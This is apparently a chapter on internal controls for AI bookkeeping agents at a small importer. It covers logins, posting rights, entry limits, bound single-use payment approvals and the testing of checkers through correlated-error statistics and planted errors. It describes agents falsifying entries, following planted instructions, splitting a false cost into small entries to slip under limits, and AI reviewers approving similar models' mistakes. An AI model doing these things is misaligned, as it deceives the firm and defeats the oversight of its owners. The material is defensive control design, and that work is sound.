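An AI agent that has no permission to post to the cash ledger account cannot invent a delivery to make cash agree with the bank. This limit works whether the false entry would have come from a mistake, a planted instruction or a decision to cheat, so a firm can set it without knowing how often agents falsify records. If the furniture importer buys an agent to process its hauliers' invoices, the owner has to decide which login the agent uses, what it may do with an entry, how large an entry can be, who can change the agent's instructions and how to cut off its access.

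### A login of its own

Connecting the agent through the bookkeeper's login gives it all her permissions, and the audit log records everything it does under her name. The owner also cannot shut the agent out without locking out the bookkeeper.

Giving the agent its own user account solves these problems if no other program shares that account. A shared login can weaken the audit trail, according to KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026).

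The agent's new login can also let one person control two steps that should be kept separate. Suppose the accounting package stops any user account from both entering an invoice and requesting its payment. If the bookkeeper enters the invoice and tells the agent to request the payment, the package treats this as the work of two users, although she directed both steps. The owner should therefore add the agent's permissions to those of everyone who can give it orders before checking for conflicts. The package also needs to record who gave each order. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, proposes linking agents to specific users so that somebody remains accountable.

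Permission checks can still miss problems that arise when agents pass work to one another. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a technology company with agents in four systems. When one agent closed a sale, others recorded the revenue, bought outside services to fulfil the contract and raised the salesperson's commission. No agent had conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 sales on which the commission exceeded the profit left after paying for the outside services. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, an accounting firm that sells advice on such problems, and they do not name the company. Their example shows how such a loss could happen, but it is not evidence of how common these losses are.

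### Read, draft or post

The owner can then decide what the agent may do with the records.

| Right | What it allows | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking at invoices, the delivery log and the ledger | The agent reveals staff pay in an email |
| Draft | Proposing an entry for somebody to post | The bookkeeper posts it without reading it |
| Post | Changing the balances | A false cost stays in the books until somebody reverses it |
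| Reverse | Cancelling an earlier entry | A genuine sale disappears from the totals |
| Approve | Letting an entry or payment go ahead | The same software proposes a payment and lets it through |

For freight invoices, the agent needs to read and draft. It may later earn permission to post. Reversing is risky because an agent that can reverse any entry can undo other people's work. The importer could let the agent reverse only entries it posted itself, for the full amount and in the current month, and have it draft all other reversals for the bookkeeper. The importer has no good reason to let the agent approve anything.

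Booth and colleagues ask how a firm can give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. One answer is to let the agent only draft entries at first, and check how accurate they are. Suppose the bookkeeper checks 59 randomly chosen freight drafts against the invoices and the delivery log, and finds no mistakes. As with the auditor's sample of journal entries, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the freight drafts were wrong. The owner might then let the agent post small freight entries and keep everything else as drafts. She would need a new sample if the agent's supplier replaced the underlying model.

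### Limits on each entry

An AI agent's right to post should come with limits. These might suit the importer if nearly all of its £60,000 of monthly freight is billed in invoices below £3,000.

| Limit | Setting | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £3,000 per entry | An entry for £18,400 |
| Ledger accounts | Debit freight costs, credit uncoded purchases | Any entry that touches cash |
| Period | The current month | An entry dated in a month the owner has already reviewed |
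| Counterparty (the other party to the transaction) | Hauliers the owner added at least 30 days ago | A haulier added this morning |

The limit on ledger accounts would have blocked the entry for an invented delivery, which hid £1,840 of missing cash. It would also have blocked the correct entry, which recorded an insurance premium, because it also credited cash. The agent would have had to leave the difference open for the bookkeeper. If a firm sets tight limits, people will have to post some correct entries by hand.

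The accounting package has to enforce these limits. If it cannot restrict a user account by ledger account or supplier, the firm can put a small program between the agent and the package to check each entry. The agent must then have no other way to enter data, because it could bypass the program by importing a spreadsheet of entries or logging in to the database.

### Who can change its instructions

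An agent's written instructions affect what it posts, so anyone who can edit them can influence the books without having permission to post. A warehouse employee might add a line telling the agent to treat every delivery billed by one haulier as completed. His name would not appear beside the resulting entries in the audit log.

The firm can keep the agent's instructions where only one or two people can edit them, save every old version and have a second person approve changes. This resembles the Clark–Wilson rule that people who certify a procedure may not run it. If the bookkeeper gives the agent its daily work, she could suggest a change to the instructions, but somebody else should make it. The agent should not be able to edit its own instructions or limits.

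COSO, the American committee whose framework many companies use for internal control, published guidance on generative AI in February 2026. It urges firms to keep libraries of instructions in controlled systems with role-based access, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*. KPMG suggests asking who can create or modify agents, and how the company reviews new models before using them. A small firm may have little control over new models, because the supplier can replace one overnight.

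### Withdrawing access

The owner may want to stop the agent because it has started making mistakes, somebody has tampered with its instructions, or she no longer needs it. Disabling its user account in the accounting package will not close its login at the bank. Programs also often use keys, long passwords that another system accepts without anybody logging in, and these may keep working after the user account is disabled. She needs a list of all the agent's logins, keys and scheduled jobs before anything goes wrong.

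Closing access quickly matters more with an agent than with a person. An agent that posts an entry every 90 seconds will post 120 more if the firm takes three hours to close its last login. Someone then has to review the agent's entries and reverse the false ones. The firm should disable the agent's user account instead of deleting it, so that the account name stays attached to those entries.

Booth and colleagues list the technical standard SCIM as one possible way to create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems. The importer could instead write down the steps for shutting off its agent and rehearse them. It also needs a way to pay hauliers while the agent is off, or the owner will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running until Friday's payments have gone out.

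### Why a written instruction is not a permission

The owner could instead tell the agent, "Never pay more than £10,000 without asking me." This is easier than setting up limits, and a good model will probably follow the instruction most of the time. But the bank's software doesn't enforce it, so if the agent requests a payment of £18,400 and its login allows that amount, the bank will make the payment.

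A language model may break an instruction, as Penrose's models did when they invented transactions. A permission works differently because another program checks it and returns the same result whatever the agent has read or concluded.

Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of entries that limits have to block, and they can cover matters that are hard to turn into a rule, such as "ask if the invoice looks odd". But the firm should not rely on them to stop a payment it could not afford to lose.

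### Tying an approval to one transaction

Suppose the bank does require the owner's approval for large payments. The agent messages her, "Marsh Haulage is due £18,400. OK to pay?", and she replies "yes". If the agent then fills in the payment form, nothing limits her approval to that amount and recipient. Finance chiefs have begun to move approval outside the AI system and attach it to the exact amount, recipient and account, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

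A bound approval is valid for one exact transaction and works only once. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) set out a detailed design for it in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*. They use "inference" to mean the model's process of working out an action, and "authority" to mean the power to carry it out. Their agent has no standing authority over money and can only make a request, in four stages.

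**The typed request.** The agent fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the action, amount, recipient and payment route. It can attach an explanation, but the explanation doesn't affect the decision.

A separate program, with no language model in it, decides whether to allow the request by comparing the form with the firm's rules. It checks that the agent is registered and has a named human owner, that the agent's authority has not expired, that the amount is within its limit and that everyone whose approval is required has given it. The program refuses the request if it can't check something important. It records a reason code for each decision, such as "approval missing", so an auditor can later run the same rules on the same facts and check whether they produce the same result.

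**The token.** If the request passes, the program issues a digitally signed permit called a token. This contains a fingerprint of the form, made with a hash function like those in tamper-evident logs, as well as an expiry time and a number for single use. The program that makes payments accepts a request only when

Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇔ Verify(τ) = 1 ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n_τ) = 1.

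Here I is the request, τ is the token and h(I) is the request's fingerprint. The four conditions are that the token is genuine, its fingerprint matches the request, the time t is before the expiry time, and nobody has used the token's number n_τ. The payment program marks the number as used in the same step as it accepts the payment, so a second attempt can't use the number before it is marked.

After a bank transfer completes, the system checks for evidence that the firm received what it paid for, and keeps the item open if there is none. It records the item's age, when to escalate it and who may write it off.

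Gong and colleagues also describe how a blockchain could enforce the tokens when several organisations need to trust the same record. They see less value in a blockchain when one firm controls all the systems, as the importer does.

### A request to pay £18,400

At the importer, a payment program holds the bank login and the agent does not. The owner must approve payments above £10,000. On Tuesday morning the agent asks to pay an invoice from Marsh Haulage.

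| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Freight agent, on the bookkeeper's orders |
| Action | Bank transfer |
| Amount | £18,400 |
| Recipient | Marsh Haulage, bank account ending 4471 |
| Ledger accounts | Debit trade payables, credit cash |
| Evidence | Invoice number and delivery numbers |

The control program finds Marsh on the supplier list with the same bank details. It finds the deliveries in the warehouse's log and confirms that no earlier invoice covers them. It then shows the owner the form itself, because the agent's summary might leave something out. She approves at 10:00, and the program issues a token that expires at 10:30.

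Now suppose the recipient changes after she approves. The agent may have read an email claiming that Marsh has moved banks, and it sends the payment program a form with an account ending 9038. The payment program computes the fingerprint again. With a toy function that multiplies the amount by 7, adds the last four digits of the recipient's bank account and keeps the last three digits of the result, the approved form gives

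7 × 18,400 + 4,471 = 133,271, or 271,

and the altered one gives

7 × 18,400 + 9,038 = 137,838, or 838.

The token contains 271, so the payment program rejects the request. If the bank details really have changed, someone has to update the supplier list and the agent has to make a new request.

The token would also fail if the agent sent the original form at 10:45, or sent it twice. But the token does not stop the importer from paying the same bill twice under two tokens. To prevent that, the control program checks that no earlier invoice has used the same deliveries.

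If the owner shuts the agent off at 10:10, the token she approved is still outstanding. Gong and colleagues say that a firm needs an explicit policy for such tokens, but they did not test what happens to them. The simplest policy for the importer is to cancel every unused token when it disables the agent. A short expiry time limits the damage if somebody forgets to cancel one.

### Thirty-six improper requests

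Gong and colleagues compared their design with two weaker ones. In the direct version, the agent's requests went straight to the program that carried them out. In the "prompt policy" version, the software running the agent checked requests first, but nothing checked them again when they were carried out.

They wrote 12 scenarios for each of four areas: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each area had two proper requests, nine improper ones and one payment for a service that never arrived, for totals of 8, 36 and 4.

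| Design | Improper requests accepted | Proper requests accepted | Failed deliveries marked complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Prompt policy | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Authority–Inference Separation | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

The prompt policy stopped the 16 requests that broke a rule from the start, such as those that were too large or had no approval. It accepted 20 others, including all eight in which the recipient or payment route changed after the check and all four that reused an old approval. The other eight relied on an out-of-date policy or an instruction planted in a document.

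This test used no language model. Gong and colleagues wrote the synthetic cases and all three designs, so each result follows from what the design checks. The results therefore don't estimate failure rates in practice, whether 20 out of 36 for real prompts or zero for real systems. The test shows that the checks work as described on these cases. It did not include stolen keys, colluding employees or a break-in at the control program itself.

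Eight proper requests also give little evidence of how often the design would block honest work. Even if they had been a random sample, eight passes would be compatible with a refusal rate of up to 31%. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested separated roles for agents with privileged computer access. The share of dangerous actions that went through fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

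### False entries that the rules allow

Suppose the agent posts a freight cost of £1,840 for a genuine haulier in the current month, but no lorry came. The entry passes every check because the amount is under the limit, the ledger accounts are permitted and the owner added the haulier years ago. A bound approval would only ensure that the firm recorded the false entry exactly as somebody had approved it.

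Gong and colleagues accept this, and leave people to correct a "wrong but valid instruction". They add that the rules can also be wrong or out of date, and that applying them consistently does not fix this.

Checking the delivery number against the warehouse's log would catch this entry, but some costs, such as a solicitor's advice by phone, leave no such record. For those, the firm depends on the approver noticing that the entry is false.

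### Many small entries

A limit on each entry can also fail when an agent posts many entries. With a limit of £3,000, an agent could post a false cost of £18,400 as eight entries of £2,300 within a few minutes. None of the 36 improper requests in Gong and colleagues' test involved splitting an amount in this way.

A cumulative limit caps the total over a period. The table shows how each of four limits would affect the eight entries if it were the only one in force.

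| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | £3,000 | All eight pass |
| All hauliers, any 24 hours | £8,000 | Three pass in a day (£6,900); a fourth would bring the total to £9,200 |
| One haulier, any 7 days | £5,000 | Two pass in a week (£4,600); a third would bring the total to £6,900 |
| All hauliers, any 30 days | £66,000 | Two pass if £60,000 of real freight is already in the books |

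The daily and weekly limits only slow the agent down. At two entries a week, it would need just over three weeks to post all eight, which gives the owner time to notice. The 30-day limit caps the total, but it has to leave room for real freight. In a quiet month with £45,000 of real costs, the limit would leave £21,000 unused, enough for all £18,400 of false entries. In a normal month, the false entries would use up the allowance early and the agent would have to send genuine invoices to the bookkeeper, who might then ask what had used it up.

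The details of the count matter:

- A limit for each calendar day would let the agent post £8,000 of entries at 23:55 and another £8,000 at 00:05. A limit for any 24 hours would not.
- Reversals should add to the total. If they reduce it, ten entries of £2,300 and nine reversals count as £2,300, although the agent has posted £43,700 of changes.
- The limit should cover all copies of the agent together. Three copies with £8,000 each could post £24,000 a day.
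- The control program should reserve the amount as soon as it issues a token. Otherwise, two requests for £1,500 could arrive together when the total stands at £6,000. Each would seem to bring it to £7,500, but together they would bring it to £9,000.

Gong and colleagues' design could apply such a limit because its control program already looks up the firm's current financial position before each decision. Their prototype did not handle simultaneous requests.

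### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

Official texts support much of this, but most of them are voluntary or unfinished. Booth and colleagues' draft for NIST consists mainly of questions, such as whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how to tie its actions to a person's authorisation. It suggests testing answers in office work, security and software development, and does not mention bookkeeping. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of them and is still inviting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and replaces "AI".

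FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has warned that AI agents may act without a person's approval or exceed their permissions, and that their steps can be hard to trace (summarised in Mayer Brown's *FINRA 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to involve people and how to restrict what agents do. A disclaimer on FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) states that the publication creates no new requirements. Existing rules apply to firms whatever technology they use.

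In January 2026, Singapore's government advised organisations to assess and limit the risks of an agent's actions in advance (IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial and technology companies proposed a framework called SAFR, which is close to a bound approval. It covers what an agent has authority to do, how to assess a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records to keep. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* says firms need such checks because agents act faster than people can step in. But SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what MAS will require later (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026)).

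MAS issued guidelines that carry more weight on 7 October 2026. They set out what it expects of all financial institutions that use any form of AI, and take effect in phases from October 2027 to October 2028. Institutions must keep an inventory of their AI systems that names the people accountable for each, and consider a system's autonomy when assessing its risks, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. They also remain responsible for AI they buy from others. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, so detailed rules on what an agent may post or pay are some way off.

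COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the five components and 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework to AI instead of creating a new framework. Its recommended controls include access restrictions that also cover suppliers' tools and plug-ins, and separation of duties based on the risk of each use, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes this supporting guidance from the 2013 framework, which COSO developed through a more formal process.

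None of these texts would bind a furniture importer, and they are less strict than the Australian Signals Directorate's advice never to give an agent broad access.

### Advice from accounting firms

The large accounting firms give more specific advice. KPMG tells companies to treat agents as privileged users, give them as few rights as possible, make their actions traceable and ensure that people can shut them down. It warns that one workflow can combine duties that a company used to divide among several people, and that agents built on the same model may share the same flaw. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend checking separation of duties across the whole chain of a transaction, and controlling changes to the software that passes work between agents as strictly as changes to an accounting system.

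KPMG, PwC and Deloitte sell services in this area, so they gain when companies worry about agents. Their advice is mostly ordinary access control, which a company can apply without hiring them. They offer little evidence of how much each measure reduces losses.

Suppliers of accounting packages often give customers an independent auditor's report on their controls, known as a SOC 1 report. KPMG warns that a standard report may not cover the risks of agents built into the package, and that customers may be unable to see or change some of the supplier's controls. The importer can still test the limits it has set. The owner can use the agent's login in a copy of the books, try to post a freight entry of £3,001, and see whether the package refuses it.

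## Choosing who checks an AI agent's entries

The furniture importer's agent can still post a false freight cost of £1,840 without breaking any of its limits, so something has to check the entry. The owner can use a program with fixed rules, a second copy of the agent's model, a different model, or a person. She can also combine them, but a second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

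| Checker | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Breaches of a written condition, such as a delivery number used twice | Errors that nobody anticipated | Very little per entry, plus time spent on false alarms | For every entry |
| A second copy of the same model | Occasional slips, such as a misread figure | Mistakes the model makes habitually | Another run of the model | For drafts that a person will read anyway |
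| A different model | Some of the first model's habitual mistakes | Mistakes common to both, and facts missing from the documents | Another run, and often a second supplier | For judgements, such as which ledger account to use |
| A person | Things that make no sense in the business, such as a delivery on a day the warehouse was shut | Much of a long, repetitive queue | Several minutes of pay per entry | For exceptions, large amounts and a random sample |

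### Fixed rules

A rule tests each entry against a condition, such as "the warehouse's log contains this delivery number". It treats the last entry of the day the same way as the first, and hidden text in an invoice can't change the result. But it catches only the problems its writer anticipated. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) describes this and the number of false alarms as weaknesses of the standard tests that auditors run on journal entries.

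*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) compared these tests with language models on 5,000 made-up postings, 50 of them anomalous. The last column of the table assumes a person spends ten minutes on each flagged posting.

| Checker | Anomalies found | False alarms | Time to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard audit rules | 50 | 942 | 165 hours |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 86 hours |
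| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 20 hours |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 10 hours |

Mistral 8B did very well, but a larger Mistral model raised 711 false alarms, so a firm can't pick a checker by its size or maker. The anomalies came from a simulator, and real ones may be harder to find. When Kadir and colleagues tested models on a real company's ledger, they had no list of true errors, so they treated the audit rules' results as correct. That test can't show whether a model finds anything the rules miss.

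The standard rules flag entries that seem unusual, but most unusual entries are genuine. A rule that checks each delivery against the warehouse's log should raise far fewer false alarms, because it tests whether the delivery happened.

### Two logins, one judgement

Suppose the accounting package accepts an entry only after a second user account has approved it. The owner sets up a "freight agent" and a "freight reviewer" and connects both to the same model. Her conflict matrix shows no conflict because the two are separate users. But both copies of the model have the same training, so if one mistakes a haulier's quotation for an invoice, the other may well do the same.

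The agent's explanation can also sway the reviewer. KPMG warns that agents "may rationalize another agent's inaccurate output", or rely on it because checking it is not part of their task, but gives no figures for how often this happens. Irina Berkon, the finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, said in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share permissions or vulnerabilities.

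In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviews on 30 pieces of software work, including code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had probably written the work, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%.

The second model may have helped because it was good at reviewing, rather than because it was different from the original model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, and a cheaper outside model scored no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study is also one researcher's preprint, and some of its review records are incomplete. Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten errors, so a firm should not assume that two approvals make an entry safe.

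### When two checkers miss the same entry

If each of two checkers misses 10% of false entries, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their mistakes are correlated, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that both checkers miss exactly the same entries. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is

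0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055,

or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Out of 1,000 false entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

An independent second checker would catch 90% of what the first one missed. If the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch only 45% and cost just as much to run.

### How often models share their mistakes

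Several studies suggest that leading models' errors are highly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

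Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the researchers' formula, the three models provide as much independent information as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 judges.

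Buying the agent and its checker from different companies does not seem to help much. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

Pairing a leading model with a smaller one that anyone can download lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose a small model misses 34% of false entries and a leading model misses 10%. About 4.4% of false entries would get past both, compared with 6% for two such leading models with a correlation of 0.56. But if the small model also wrongly flags 34% of genuine entries, a company with 4,000 entries a day would have to investigate about 1,360 false alarms daily.

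Adding more models has limits too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that on 5.2% of maths questions, all 67 models tested were wrong. That was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlation between pairs of models, though it rests on only 17 questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

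Some pairs of models are less similar. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. None of these studies tested bookkeeping, so a firm needs to measure how similar its planned pair is on the kind of entries it keeps.

### Models that favour similar work

A reviewer that shares the agent's mistakes will tend to approve them. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

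Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI graders favoured models that answered similarly to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, scored against the correct answers, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%.

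At the importer, a reviewer with this bias might accept a freight charge recorded under warehouse repairs because it would have recorded the charge there too. The reviewer could make this mistake without being loyal to the agent or knowing which model wrote the entry.

### Separate context and separate evidence

Besides using a different model, the owner can make a checker more independent by hiding the agent's reasoning from it. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions agreed with them. So that the second model has no proposed entry to agree with, the importer could give it only the invoice and have it choose a ledger account from scratch. A simple program could then compare its choice with the agent's.

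Separate evidence matters more than separate models. If three models read the same forged invoice, they may all conclude that the goods were delivered, even if each reasons correctly. A program that checks the warehouse's log would find no delivery. Citigroup, too, caught the $81 trillion credit only when someone looked at different figures.

The owner should therefore give the second checker its own source of facts before paying for a second supplier. That source has to pass the independence test for both the agent and the bookkeeper.

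### Can a person check everything?

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time. The figure was 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. These results are a good reason to pair a person with a model, as long as the person reads the entries.

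Reading every entry takes a lot of time. Suppose a larger company's agent posts 4,000 entries a day, and a person spends two minutes on each. That comes to 133 hours a day, the work of about 17 full-time reviewers. Two minutes is enough to compare an entry with its invoice, but not to call the haulier.

The reviewers may also stop paying attention and accept what a computer proposes without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, which asks permission before it runs a command, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

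In Anthropic's more telling test, which used dangerous commands, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to a summary by Hyrax, a website for software developers. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests. An automatic checker stopped 89%, and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic sells that checker as part of its product, and an accountant reading journal entries may do better than a programmer who wants to continue working. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person is always the best checker.

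Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which set out a whole piece of work in advance. People may read more carefully when they have a few substantial decisions to make. If so, a reviewer would be more useful checking 50 doubtful entries than 4,000 ordinary ones.

### What happened to review at a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, they were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

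| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

People continued to approve about half of all changes without comment. This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon human review, because busy reviewers can keep clicking "approve".

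Quality at the company did not obviously drop. Engineers cancelled no larger a share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no rise in follow-up repairs. These rough measures miss many defects, but they are a fair argument against requiring a person to read everything. They are less reassuring for accounting, because faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, while a false freight cost of £1,840 does neither and can stay in the books for years.

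### A workable division

The larger company can divide the checking so that people see only a small part of the 4,000 entries:

- Rules check every entry against its limits, delivery numbers and earlier invoices.
- Other programs compare balances with outside evidence, such as bank and supplier statements that the agent can't change.
- People investigate the exceptions from both, together with a random sample of entries that raised no alarm.

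Suppose the rules flag 1% of entries, or 40 a day, and the company adds 59 others at random. At ten minutes each, the 99 entries take 16.5 hours, so the company needs about two full-time reviewers instead of 17. Each reviewed entry also gets five times as much time, which lets the reviewer find the delivery or call the supplier.

A different model could check the choice of ledger account, which fixed rules check poorly. The model should be able to send an entry to a person but not to release one that a rule has stopped. If it flags another 40 entries a day, the company needs a third reviewer.

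The random sample is the only part of the human review that can find errors the automatic checks never flag. It is also easy to cut when people are busy, because most of the entries in it will be correct. A month of 20 working days gives a sample of 1,180 entries. If all of them are correct, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.25% of its entries are wrong. Up to about 200 of the month's 80,000 entries could still be false, so large payments need their own check, such as a bound approval.

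The reviewers also need to understand each calculation and have access to the information behind it, as Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told The Daily Upside. Attention fell after 50 requests in Anthropic's test, so it would make sense to split the 99 entries into several short sessions.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

When entries contain no errors, a careful reviewer leaves the same records as one who approves everything. The company can tell them apart by planting errors. Someone outside the review team, such as the internal auditor, writes false drafts with realistic documents and keeps a list of them. A program mixes the drafts into the review queue and withdraws them before they reach the ledger, whether or not the reviewers caught them. At the end of each day, the auditor confirms that none reached the ledger.

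Suppose the auditor plants 200 errors. The agent's model, acting as a reviewer, misses 20, a different model misses 20, and 11 of these are the same errors. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed only about two. Working backwards through the earlier formula gives a correlation of

(0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5.

The test is small, so the true share that both models miss could easily be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The company should keep adding to the results and start again when a supplier replaces either model.

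The company can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors the random sample contained. If the human reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and find eight real ones in a month's sample, the sample probably contained about ten real errors.

The errors need to be of several kinds. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) added five kinds of anomaly to four real companies' ledgers, then ran programs that rank postings by how unusual they look. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three programs each put an average of 98 anomalies in their top 100. Nearly all were postings to a ledger account that nobody had used before. A fourth program found only a third as many anomalies but covered more kinds. Counting hits alone would have ranked it far below the others.

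Telling a checker which of its alarms were correct may not broaden the range of anomalies it finds. Gronewald and colleagues fed the results of each review back into another program, using a made-up ledger with eight kinds of anomaly. The program found more anomalies per 100 entries reviewed, up from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of kinds it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

The auditor at the larger company might therefore plant an invented delivery, a second copy of a real invoice under another supplier's name, a cost in the wrong month and an entry made only to clear a difference. He can also remove a genuine entry from a copy of the books to see whether the comparison with outside evidence reveals the gap. A good score reflects performance only on the kinds of error he thought to test.

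### Does all this checking cancel the saving?

If people had to read every entry, much of the saving from using the agent would disappear. Suppose clerks at the larger company used to enter the 4,000 daily transactions by hand, at four minutes each. That took 267 hours a day, the work of about 33 people. Employing 17 reviewers would use up about half of the saving before the company had paid for the agent. With three reviewers, the company would keep most of the saving, though it would also have to pay someone to write the rules and plant the errors.

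The Stanford and MIT study of AI bookkeeping tools suggests that a firm can keep accountants in charge and still save time. Garner Health, an American company with nearly 750 employees, has only four people in accounting and uses Claude for work that includes bank reconciliations and the monthly close. Its finance chief told The Daily Upside that his staff still need the expertise "to understand what good looks like". His account shows how much some companies already expect a few reviewers to cover, though not how accurate the books are.

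The furniture importer doesn't need such an elaborate arrangement. If it gets about 30 freight invoices a month, the warehouse manager can check them all against his log in an hour. A second model would cost money and add little.

The objection is strongest for work that can't be checked against a simple rule or an outside record, such as estimating how much of the importer's stock will never sell. Reviewing that estimate properly means going through the stock and the sales figures again, which may take nearly as long as making it. An agent could still prepare a first draft, but the firm shouldn't count on saving much time.
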